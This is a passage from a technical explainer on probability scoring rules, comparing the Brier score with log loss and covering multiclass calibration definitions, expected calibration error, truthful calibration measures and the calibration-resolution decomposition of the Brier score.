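| (0.7, 0.29, 0.01) | 0.016 | 0.156 |
| (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) | 0.177 | 0.252 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.14 | infinite |

The reports (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.7, 0.29, 0.01) get almost the same Brier penalty, but the log loss penalty is about seven times larger for the second, which gives class 3 a probability of 1% when the true probability is 10%. The Brier penalty depends on the differences between the reported and true probabilities, while the log loss penalty depends on their ratios. For small errors, the log loss penalty, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is roughly half the sum of (p_i − q_i)²/q_i. An error of one percentage point therefore adds more to the log loss penalty for an unlikely class than for a likely one.

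### Certainty and ruin

The Brier score can't exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen, which has a one-column Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. A 99.99% forecast would raise the one-column score only to 0.9998 but double the log loss to 9.2.

A single case can therefore dominate an average log loss. If a classifier gives zero probability to the correct class in one of 1,000 test cases, its average is infinite, however good the other 999 forecasts are. Programmers usually avoid this by clipping (replacing zeros with a tiny number), but the choice of number affects the result. That one case adds 0.035 to the average if zeros are replaced with 10⁻¹⁵, and 0.016 if they are replaced with 10⁻⁷. It can add at most 0.002 to the average Brier score. *RCProb* (2026), which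 extracts readable rules from ensembles of decision trees, reports the Brier score beside log loss because the Brier score is bounded and doesn't depend on clipping.

The infinite penalty in log loss corresponds to a bettor losing all their money. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains this with a betting rule that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on an event and a bettor believes its probability is 60%. Kelly's rule is to stake 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 20% of the bettor's money each time. If 60% is correct, the logarithm of the bettor's money grows by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020 per bet. The bettor's expected log loss is lower than that of someone who says 50% by exactly this amount. A bettor who is certain of the event stakes everything and loses it all the first time the event doesn't happen.

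### When the forecaster who gave the truth less gets the better score

Log loss ignores how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the classes that did not occur. Statisticians call such a score local, and Bernardo showed that log loss is essentially the only proper local score for three or more classes. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) also studies a looser kind of locality, in which a score can use the probabilities of the outcome and its neighbours, such as the numbers just above and below a count. Many proper scores are local in this looser sense, but the Brier score is not local in either sense because it uses every entry of the forecast.

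As a result, the Brier score and log loss can disagree about which of two forecasts is better. Suppose class 1 occurs.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) | 0.454 | 0.799 |

The forecast that gave class 1 a probability of 45% has the better Brier score, although the other gave it 50%. This is because (0.5, 0.5, 0) puts all its remaining probability on one wrong class, and squaring penalizes one large error more than two small ones.

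If a forecast gives the true class a probability of s, its Brier score ranges from (1 − s)² × K/(K − 1), when the rest is spread evenly over the other classes, to 2(1 − s)², when the rest is all on one class. With two classes these limits are equal, so the Brier score and log loss always rank individual forecasts in the same order. With many classes, the upper limit is nearly twice the lower, and the rankings can differ. Among a thousand classes, a forecast that gives the true class 30% and spreads the rest evenly has a Brier score of 0.49, which is better than the 0.50 for a forecast that gives 50% each to the true class and one wrong class, although the second forecast has the better log loss.

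### Bickel's exam data

How often the choice between the Brier score and log loss matters in practice depends on the forecasts. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) compares how people rank by log loss and by the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the Brier score and so gives the same rankings as the Brier score.

Bickel drew each simulated person's log score at random between the score of a uniform forecast and a perfect score, which fixed the probability they had given to the correct answer. Bickel then drew their quadratic score at random from the range possible for that probability. With 200 people and 500 repetitions, the average rank correlation between the two scores was 1 for questions with two possible answers, 0.983 for four and 0.956 for eight. The real agreement is probably lower, because the simulation left out everyone who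 did worse than a uniform forecast, and the two scores diverge most among bad forecasts.

The real data came from a midterm exam in decision analysis at Stanford University, which 1,030 students took over five years. It had 15 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, and students gave a probability to each answer. Bickel worked out how the quadratic score would have ranked the same answers. Its rank correlation with the log score ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and was 0.991 for the total exam score. The students were answering under log scoring, and they might have given more extreme probabilities if the penalty for a mistaken 0% had been smaller.

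Individual students' ranks can change a lot even when the two scores are highly correlated. On an average question, a tenth of the students would have dropped by about 5% of the class or more under the quadratic score, and on one question by at least 21%. On another question, 28.4% of the class would have been involved in a reversal, where a student scored at least as well as someone who had given the correct answer a higher probability. Bickel thought that instructors would find such results hard to defend, and recommended log scoring when rankings matter.

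The quadratic and log scores agreed less in earlier experiments by Staël von Holstein. In one, 72 people forecast stock prices by giving probabilities to five possible outcomes, and the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 across ten sessions. In another, 30 people forecast the weather, and one moved up 11 places when Bickel switched the scoring from log to quadratic.

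Bickel also examined risk-averse forecasters, who can gain by reporting probabilities less extreme than their beliefs when their pay depends on a proper score. The effect was small unless the stakes were large relative to their risk tolerance. In an example where risk tolerance was ten times the reward for a perfect forecast, the largest adjustment to a reported probability was below four percentage points under every score. Log scoring had the smallest maximum adjustment despite its unlimited penalty, but this comparison depends on how the scores are put on a common scale.

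### When a wrong answer beats a right one

Suppose again that class 1 occurs. The forecast (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) counts as correct for accuracy because it gives class 1 the highest probability, and its Brier score is 0.653. The forecast (0.45, 0.55, 0) has the wrong top class but a better Brier score, 0.605. Log loss also ranks the second forecast better, at 0.799 against 1.079, because it gives class 1 more probability.

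Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, consider this a flaw. They want a score to be "superior", meaning that every forecast with the correct top class scores better than every forecast with a wrong one. Their penalized Brier score adds (K − 1)/K, the worst Brier score a forecast with the correct top class can get, whenever the top class is wrong. With three classes the penalty is 2/3, so (0.45, 0.55, 0) now scores 1.272, while (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) still scores 0.653.

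The proof that the penalized score is still strictly proper contains a mistake. It assumes that an honest forecaster is never penalized, so their expected score is the same as without the penalty. But an honest forecaster who believes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) will have the wrong top class 30% of the time and receives an average penalty of 0.2.

The conclusion still holds by a different argument, which *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) gives. The penalty is a constant multiple of the error rate. Accuracy is a proper score, so an honest report minimises the expected penalty. It is also the only report that minimises the expected Brier score, so any other report has a worse expected total. The argument works for a penalty of any size.

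The argument requires a rule for ties that picks exactly one top class. The code released with the 2024 paper instead counts a tied forecast as correct if the true class is among those tied for first place, so a uniform forecast is never penalized. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a forecaster who reports them expects a Brier score of 0.62 plus an average penalty of 0.333, for a total of 0.953. A forecaster who reports (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) expects only 0.667, so the penalized score is not proper under this tie rule.

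The code could easily fix its handling of ties by always awarding a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed order, or by splitting the credit, as Gneiting and Raftery do when they define accuracy for tied forecasts. With split credit, a uniform forecast over three classes would receive two thirds of the penalty. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so Ahmadian concludes that the tie rule did not affect the reported experiments. But ties can occur at the start of training or when a computer stores numbers at low precision.

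The published penalty is also larger than necessary. A forecast with the wrong top class can score close to 0.5 at best, so a penalty just above (K − 1)/K − 1/2 is enough to make every such forecast score worse than every forecast with the right top class. For three classes, this threshold is 1/6, a quarter of the published penalty.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained neural networks on nine datasets, mostly from motion sensors, and chose which version of each network to keep by either the ordinary or the penalized Brier score. They compared the results by macro-F1, a measure of how well a classifier identifies each class, averaged over the classes. The penalized score led to a higher macro-F1 in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.03 and 7.14 points on a 100-point scale. In the 2026 follow-up, macro-F1 tended to rise with the size of the penalty on ten-class problems, but the trend was not distinguishable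 from noise, and it did not appear on a problem with 47 classes.

I think the case for the penalized score is weak unless the user only wants the top class. A forecast of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is barely more useful than a uniform guess, and the two get nearly the same ordinary Brier score. A larger penalty also brings the score closer to a plain count of errors.

### Rare events

The two scores differ most on rare events. Suppose a machine part fails on 1% of flights. One forecaster always predicts a failure probability of 0.01%, and another always predicts 2%.

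| Forecast | Brier penalty | Log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000196 | 0.036 |
| 2% | 0.000200 | 0.003 |

The forecasts of 2% and 0.01% are both about one percentage point from the true rate of 1%, so their Brier penalties are almost the same, with 0.01% scoring very slightly better. But 2% is twice the true rate, while 0.01% is a hundredth of it, and the log loss penalty for 0.01% is about twelve times larger. The two scores rank these forecasters in opposite orders. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) treats such disagreements between proper scores as a reason not to use proper scores to compare models' calibration.

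The difference also affects how much data an evaluation needs. The score gap between the 0.01% forecast and an honest 1% forecast reaches twice its standard error after roughly 1,600 flights with the Brier score, but after about 640 with log loss. For the gap between the 2% forecast and the honest 1%, log loss needs roughly 2,000 flights and the Brier score about 1,600.

The Brier score weights all the thresholds in the road-salting example evenly, whereas Gneiting and Raftery show that log loss weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). That weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%. If an airline would ground a plane over a 0.5% chance of failure, the difference between a forecast of 0.01% and one of 2% determines whether the plane flies, but it barely changes the Brier score.

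### Symmetry or locality

Theorists have tried to settle the choice by listing properties that a good score should have and showing that only one score has them. Reinhard Selten argued for the quadratic score this way in 1998. His main requirement, which Bickel describes, was the symmetric penalty that Savage had studied. Selten called it neutrality.

Log loss is not neutral, meaning that swapping the true probability and the forecast can change the penalty. If the true chance of an event is 10% and the forecast is 1%, the penalty is 0.144. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 10%, it is 0.071. The Brier penalty is 0.016 in both cases. One reason to want neutrality is that if two theories predict 1% and 10%, and nobody knows which is right, choosing one should not risk a larger penalty than choosing the other. Neutrality alone doesn't single out the Brier score, because a version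 that gives the classes different weights is also neutral. The score also has to treat all classes alike.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, starts from three other requirements and reaches the opposite conclusion. The score for a set of forecasts must be the sum of the individual scores, and it must be strictly proper and local. Only log loss meets all three requirements. Benedetti adds that, for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of log loss. The approximation works best for events with a probability near one half, where both scores penalize small errors almost equally. At a true probability of 1%, the log loss penalty for a very small error is about 25 times the Brier penalty.

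The two arguments are compatible, since each assumes a property that the other score lacks, so the choice depends on whether locality or symmetry matters more. In favour of locality, Bickel notes that log loss is the only score that agrees with Bayesian updating. Suppose someone initially trusts two forecasters equally. If one gave the outcome 50% and the other 45%, the odds should shift to 10 to 9 in favour of the first, whatever they said about the other classes. The Brier score can favour the second forecaster instead, as it does for forecasts of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) when the first class occurs.

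Gneiting and Raftery point out that atmospheric scientists often want credit for probability placed near the outcome, which a local score can't give. The Brier score doesn't give it either, so this is an argument for scores such as the ranked probability score. A stronger objection to log loss is its treatment of tiny probabilities. A forecaster who calls a one-in-a-billion event impossible has an infinite expected log loss, the same as one who is certain of the wrong class. Calling that event impossible raises the expected Brier score by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

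### Training on the Brier score

Both scores can also serve as training losses, but they behave differently in training. A neural network's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the network according to the slope of the loss with respect to the logits, and this slope differs between the two scores.

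Suppose there are two classes, and let p be the probability of the class that occurred. The slope with respect to the difference between the logits has size 1 − p for log loss and 4p(1 − p)² for the Brier score. Both are 0.5 when p = 0.5. But if the network is confidently wrong, with p = 0.001, the slope is 0.999 for log loss and only 0.004 for the Brier score. A network trained on the Brier score therefore learns very slowly from its worst mistakes. This is a drawback if the labels are right. It can help if some labels are wrong, because the network is less likely to fit the wrong labels.

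*Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two losses by training two neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer, to predict American college basketball games. Training on the Brier score instead of log loss slightly improved the one-column Brier score, from 0.1617 to 0.1589 for the LSTM and from 0.1638 to 0.1609 for the Transformer. Accuracy fell slightly, from 73.3% to 72.8% for the LSTM and from 73.6% to 73.0% for the Transformer.

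*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a theoretical case for log loss. It models training as a process in which learning more about each case takes more resources. Log loss rewards sharper distinctions between cases more strongly than the Brier score does, so a model trained on it learns more, and its predictions are at least as useful for any later decision. This result depends on how the Brier score is scaled. It holds for the one-column score and, barely, for Brier's own scale, but not for any larger multiple.

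Many experiments on "square loss" apply squared error directly to the logits, without softmax, whereas the Brier score applies it to probabilities. The outputs in these experiments can be negative or add up to more than 1. The loss's slope with respect to the logits is proportional to the error, so it doesn't vanish when the network is confidently wrong. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found that square loss matched or beat log loss on accuracy in 22 of 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) found similar accuracy and a smaller calibration error with square loss, including on synthetic data with small networks.

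Squared error on the logits and squared error on the probabilities have the same ideal output, but with real data they can produce quite different networks, so these results are not evidence about training on the Brier score. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) combines log loss with a squared penalty on the logits of the wrong classes, which pulls them towards zero. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a family of strictly proper scores, computed on the probabilities, as training losses for models that generate text. The family has an adjustable exponent, and an exponent of 2 gives the Brier score.

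## Calibration with many classes and the errors that measure it

Calibration is easy to check for yes-or-no events. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain should be wet. A forecast over several classes contains several probabilities, and researchers check them in three ways. A classifier can pass one check and fail another, so calling it "calibrated" is ambiguous without saying which definition is meant.

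### Three definitions

Here f(X) is the probability vector that a classifier gives to a random case X, f_k(X) is its entry for class k, and Y is the class that occurs.

Full calibration means that, among all cases with the same probability vector p, every class occurs with its stated probability:

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } p$$

Calibration requires that, among the days with a forecast of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for dry, rainy and snowy weather, 70% are dry, 20% rainy and 10% snowy. Meteorologists call this property reliability, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) defines it this way for any number of classes. Machine-learning researchers also call it canonical or multiclass calibration.

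Class-wise calibration takes one class at a time and ignores the rest of the vector:

$$P(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every probability } s$$

All the days with a 20% chance of rain now form one group, however the forecasts divide the other 80% between dry and snow.

Confidence calibration looks only at the highest probability in each vector, which is the classifier's confidence:

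$$P\big(Y = \arg\max_k f_k(X) \mid \max_k f_k(X) = s\big) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

Of all predictions with a confidence of 70%, whichever class they favour, 70% must be right.

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) shows that full calibration implies class-wise calibration. If rain occurs 20% of the time after each forecast vector that gives it 20%, it also occurs 20% of the time across all those forecasts combined. By the same reasoning, full calibration implies confidence calibration.

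With two classes, full and class-wise calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration is still weaker. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) describe all three as equivalent in this case in their survey *Classifier Calibration*, but a counterexample shows otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on half of all days, and it rains on 80% of them. On the other half the forecast is 30%, and it rains on 40%. The forecaster's confidence in the favoured outcome is 70% every day. That outcome occurs 80% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, which averages to 70%, so the forecaster is confidence calibrated although both probabilities of rain are wrong.

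### Forecasts that pass one test and fail another

Suppose a classifier always forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the classes occur with frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its top class is right 60% of the time, as forecast, so it has confidence calibration. It fails the class-wise test, and therefore the full test, because class 2 occurs a third as often as forecast and class 3 three times as often.

A classifier can also pass both weaker tests and still fail the full one. Suppose it issues the six orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) equally often, with these results:

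| Forecast | How often classes 1, 2 and 3 occur |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.15, 0.5, 0.35) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.35, 0.15, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.05, 0.25) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.05, 0.25, 0.7) |

The upper three forecasts are the even permutations of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which keep its cyclic order, and the lower three are the odd ones. Class 1 gets a probability of 0.6 in one forecast of each kind. It occurs 50% of the time after the even one and 70% of the time after the odd one, which averages to 60%. The errors cancel in the same way at 0.3 and 0.1, and for the other two classes, so class-wise calibration holds. The top class occurs 60% of the time overall, so confidence calibration also holds. But none of the six vectors matches the class frequencies that follow it. Someone who bet on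 the top class at even odds whenever the forecast was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would expect to win 60% of the bets but win only half.

Class-wise calibration does not imply confidence calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 cases:

| Forecast | Cases | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
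| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Every class passes the class-wise test. Class 1, for instance, gets a probability of 0.4 in 20 cases and occurs in 8 of them. But the confidence test includes a probability of 0.4 only where it is the highest in the vector. This happens in 20 cases, and the top class is correct in 7 of them, or 35%.

Researchers often use the weaker definitions because full calibration is hard to test. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes. Even if a classifier rounded every probability to the nearest tenth, there would be 66 possible vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten, which is about nine times the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

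### Expected calibration error

A classifier rarely states exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers sort its predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

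Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 200 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

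The ECE is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.071. With a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.779 and the accuracy 0.72, for an ECE of 0.059. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, so merging the bins lets these errors partly cancel. Binned estimates are also biased when data are limited.

Forecasters grouped predictions like this long before machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

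ECE spread through deep learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used it as the main measure, with a formula from a 2015 paper by Naeini and co-authors. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce log loss by becoming more confident. They also proposed correcting the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax.

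Guo and colleagues used "perfect calibration" to mean only confidence calibration, which is also all that ECE measures. ECE is zero both for the classifier that always forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and for the one that issues the six orderings. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed a class-wise ECE, which computes the gaps for each class separately and averages them over the classes. The class-wise ECE is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.133 for the constant forecast, but still zero for the six orderings.

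The difference between confidence calibration and class-wise calibration matters for real networks. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a network trained on CIFAR-10, then tested its calibration by drawing 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities. A calibrated network should have about the same ECE on real labels as on these. The ECE was higher on the artificial labels than on the real ones in 170 of the 10,000 sets, which gives a p-value of 0.017, so the test did not reject confidence calibration at the 1% level. The same kind of test rejected class-wise calibration with a p-value below 0.0001. One class occurred more often than predicted in every bin, and a single temperature cannot correct one class without changing the others.

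### What researchers recommended in 2025 and 2026

ECE is still the metric that scientific publications commonly report, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject. Researchers who want to replace ECE disagree about which of its flaws most needs fixing.

Some researchers object to binning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, uses SmoothECE, which replaces bins with a smooth weighting of nearby predictions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose rankECE, which compares cases whose predicted probabilities are neighbours. They show that it approximates the true ECE better than binned versions, although no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without assumptions about the data. *V-ECE* (2026) criticises existing estimators for not guaranteeing that they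 err in only one direction.

Better averaging does not help if the measure tests the wrong definition of calibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that most calibration errors in use can be zero for a classifier that is far from calibrated, and recommends "proper calibration errors", which are zero only under full calibration. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, instead measure miscalibration by how it affects the goals of the people who will use the forecasts to make decisions.

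Others use ECE only as a secondary measure. *JUCAL* (2026), which introduces a calibration method for classifiers, treats very high values as a sign of trouble but warns that a useless model can have a low value. It also reports log loss and the Brier score. This seems the safest practice, because a smoother ECE may be more accurate but still doesn't measure whether the forecasts are informative.

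### Why calibration error is not a proper score

A proper score can be computed from one forecast and its outcome, but calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days and it rains on seven of them, the calibration error is zero, but no single forecast was calibrated or miscalibrated. For a single yes-or-no forecast, ECE is the absolute error |p − y|, and a forecaster can lower its expected value by claiming to be certain when they are not.

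Even with unlimited data, the Brier score does not measure calibration. In the earlier weather example, the classifier that uses air pressure to give the true probabilities is fully calibrated. The classifier that ignores pressure and predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) every day is also fully calibrated, because those are the base rates. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.42 and the second has 0.56.

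The base-rate forecast is always calibrated, and there are many other calibrated forecasts between it and the true probabilities. Bröcker shows that a forecast is fully calibrated if and only if it is the conditional probability of the classes given some information. That information can be irrelevant. For example, a weather forecaster who uses only the day of the week, and knows how often each kind of weather occurs on each day, is perfectly calibrated. Zero calibration error therefore doesn't identify the true probabilities, whereas a strictly proper score reaches its best expected value only at the true probabilities.

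This has misled people in practice. Gupta and Ramdas compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers by class-wise ECE, and a form of histogram binning did best. It replaces each class probability with how often that class occurred among cases in the same bin. They did not rescale the new probabilities to add up to 1. Resin reexamined the result and found that on CIFAR-100 the method cut the class-wise calibration error to less than a tenth of its original value, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

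### Calibration without any knowledge

A base-rate forecaster has to know the base rates. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can end up calibrated without knowing them, even when an opponent chooses the weather.

An opponent who controls the weather can always beat a forecaster who does not randomise, by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster instead picks at random between 49% and 51%, and the opponent has to choose the weather before the draw, the opponent can't know whether the forecast will be above or below 50%. Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable way of randomising brings the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

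Hart (2022) gives a short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts*. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including how the opponent randomises, announcing the resulting chance of rain each day would be enough for calibration. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that one randomised strategy works against every opponent. This strategy needs at most N³ days to bring the calibration error down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1.

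*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead. They also show how an expert can correct for miscalibration without discarding what they know. Each day, the expert replaces the planned forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same planned forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when they meant to say 70%, they now say 40%. Over time, this lowers the Brier score by at least the amount miscalibration had added. The new forecasts need not be calibrated, but a second, randomised procedure guarantees both calibration and the lower score.

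Calibration still matters to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee of no regret, meaning that in the long run, someone who takes the forecasts at face value could not have done better by choosing a different fixed response to any particular forecast. A town that uses calibrated forecasts to decide when to salt its roads has no reason to treat a 20% chance of snow as if it were 10%. It might still do much better with a forecaster who can tell snowy days from clear ones.

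### Measures that reward honest reports

With limited data, an honest forecaster can expect a higher calibration error than a dishonest one. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can minimise the expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them. Truthfulness is like propriety, but for a whole collection of forecasts.

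One of their examples repeats a cycle of three days. The first day is equally likely to be rainy or dry, the second is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster gives a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of rain. Over 100 cycles, the number of rainy first days will typically be about four away from 50, so the honest forecaster has an ECE of about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster can get an ECE of exactly zero by giving a false forecast on one of the predictable days in each cycle. If the first day is rainy, they say 50% again on the second, which they know will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% again on the third, which they know will be rainy. It then rains on exactly half of the days they forecast 50%. Their Brier score is twice the honest forecaster's, 0.33 against 0.17.

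Haghtalab and colleagues found that existing calibration errors were far from truthful. Proper scores are truthful by definition, but they do not measure calibration. A forecaster who correctly says 50% for every flip of a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.5 however many flips there are, whereas a calibration error ought to shrink towards zero. Haghtalab and colleagues instead compute a smoothed calibration error on a random half of the cases. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so they gain little by skewing later forecasts to cancel them. Honest reporting gives an error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

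Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that a forecaster can cheat on every calibration measure known before theirs by replacing all its probabilities with their average. This never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In the 200 predictions above, stating the average confidence of 0.779 every time would lower the ECE from 0.071 to 0.059 through the cancellation already described.

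Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider yes-or-no cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities can expect an ECE of about 0.032 from chance alone. Someone who says 50% every time can expect about 0.010, because all 1,000 cases share a bin and the chance errors average out more. The truthful forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.33 compared with 0.50.

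Hartline and colleagues remove the advantage by changing how the bins are weighted. For T yes-or-no forecasts r_t with outcomes y_t, they add up the errors in each bin, square the total, and divide by T² for every bin:

$$\frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{m} \Big( \sum_{t \in B_m} (r_t - y_t) \Big)^2$$

The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared sum of errors by T times the size of the bin, instead of by T². Chance then adds roughly ten times as much error with ten bins as with one, so forecasters can lower their expected error by making all their forecasts alike. With T², chance adds the same amount for any set of bins, because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. If the true probabilities are p_t, that amount is Σp_t(1 − p_t)/T². The rest of the expected error is zero when each forecast r_t equals p_t, so honest forecasts minimize the expected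 error. The recommended measure uses two bins with a random boundary between them, and averages the error over all possible boundaries.

Truthfulness doesn't make the measure a substitute for the Brier score. If the true probability of each case is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected error over 1,000 cases is about 0.00017 for an honest forecaster and 0.00025 for one who always says 50%. The honest forecaster's error is lower, but both errors shrink towards zero as cases accumulate because both forecasters are calibrated.

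Lu and colleagues extend the method to full and class-wise calibration. Confidence calibration needs an extra correction, because a forecaster can choose which class gets the highest probability. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). An honest report has a confidence of 0.5, and chance contributes in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reporting (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) gives class 2 a confidence of 0.4, which also matches its true probability, and lowers the contribution to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The correction adds the error rate, scaled to shrink as the number of cases grows, which brings the totals to 0.75 for the honest report and 0.84 for the other.

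They then compared versions of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, all after temperature scaling. With the usual confidence error, moving from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality. Their truthful errors gave the same ordering with either number of bins, and the versions that predicted better had lower errors.

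## Splitting the Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

For any set of forecasts over any number of classes, the Brier score equals a calibration term, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. The calibration term is zero only if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Resolution is larger when the forecasts separate cases with different outcome frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is.

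### The derivation

The decomposition groups cases that received exactly the same probability vector. Each group has a forecast p and a vector c, which gives the proportion of its cases in each class. For example, if a forecaster gave probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for dry, rainy and snowy weather on 50 days, and 30 were dry, 15 rainy and 5 snowy, that group has c = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

A case scores 1 − 2p_i + |p|² if class i occurs, which happens in a fraction c_i of the group. The group's average score is therefore

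$$1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i c_i + |p|^2 = |p - c|^2 + 1 - |c|^2$$

This is the algebra that proved the Brier score strictly proper, with the observed frequencies c in place of the true probabilities q.

Now average over all the cases, so that each group counts in proportion to its size. With a bar for this average,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \overline{|p - c|^2} + \overline{1 - |c|^2}$$

The average of |p − c|² is the calibration term. The average of 1 − |c|² is the refinement, which is the score the forecaster would have received by stating c instead of p in each group.

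Refinement depends partly on the forecaster and partly on how hard the questions are. The base rates b separate the two. Expanding the squared distance between c and b gives |c|² − 2Σc_ib_i + |b|². Averaged over all cases, c is equal to b, so the middle part averages to −2|b|² and

$$\overline{|c - b|^2} = \overline{|c|^2} - |b|^2$$

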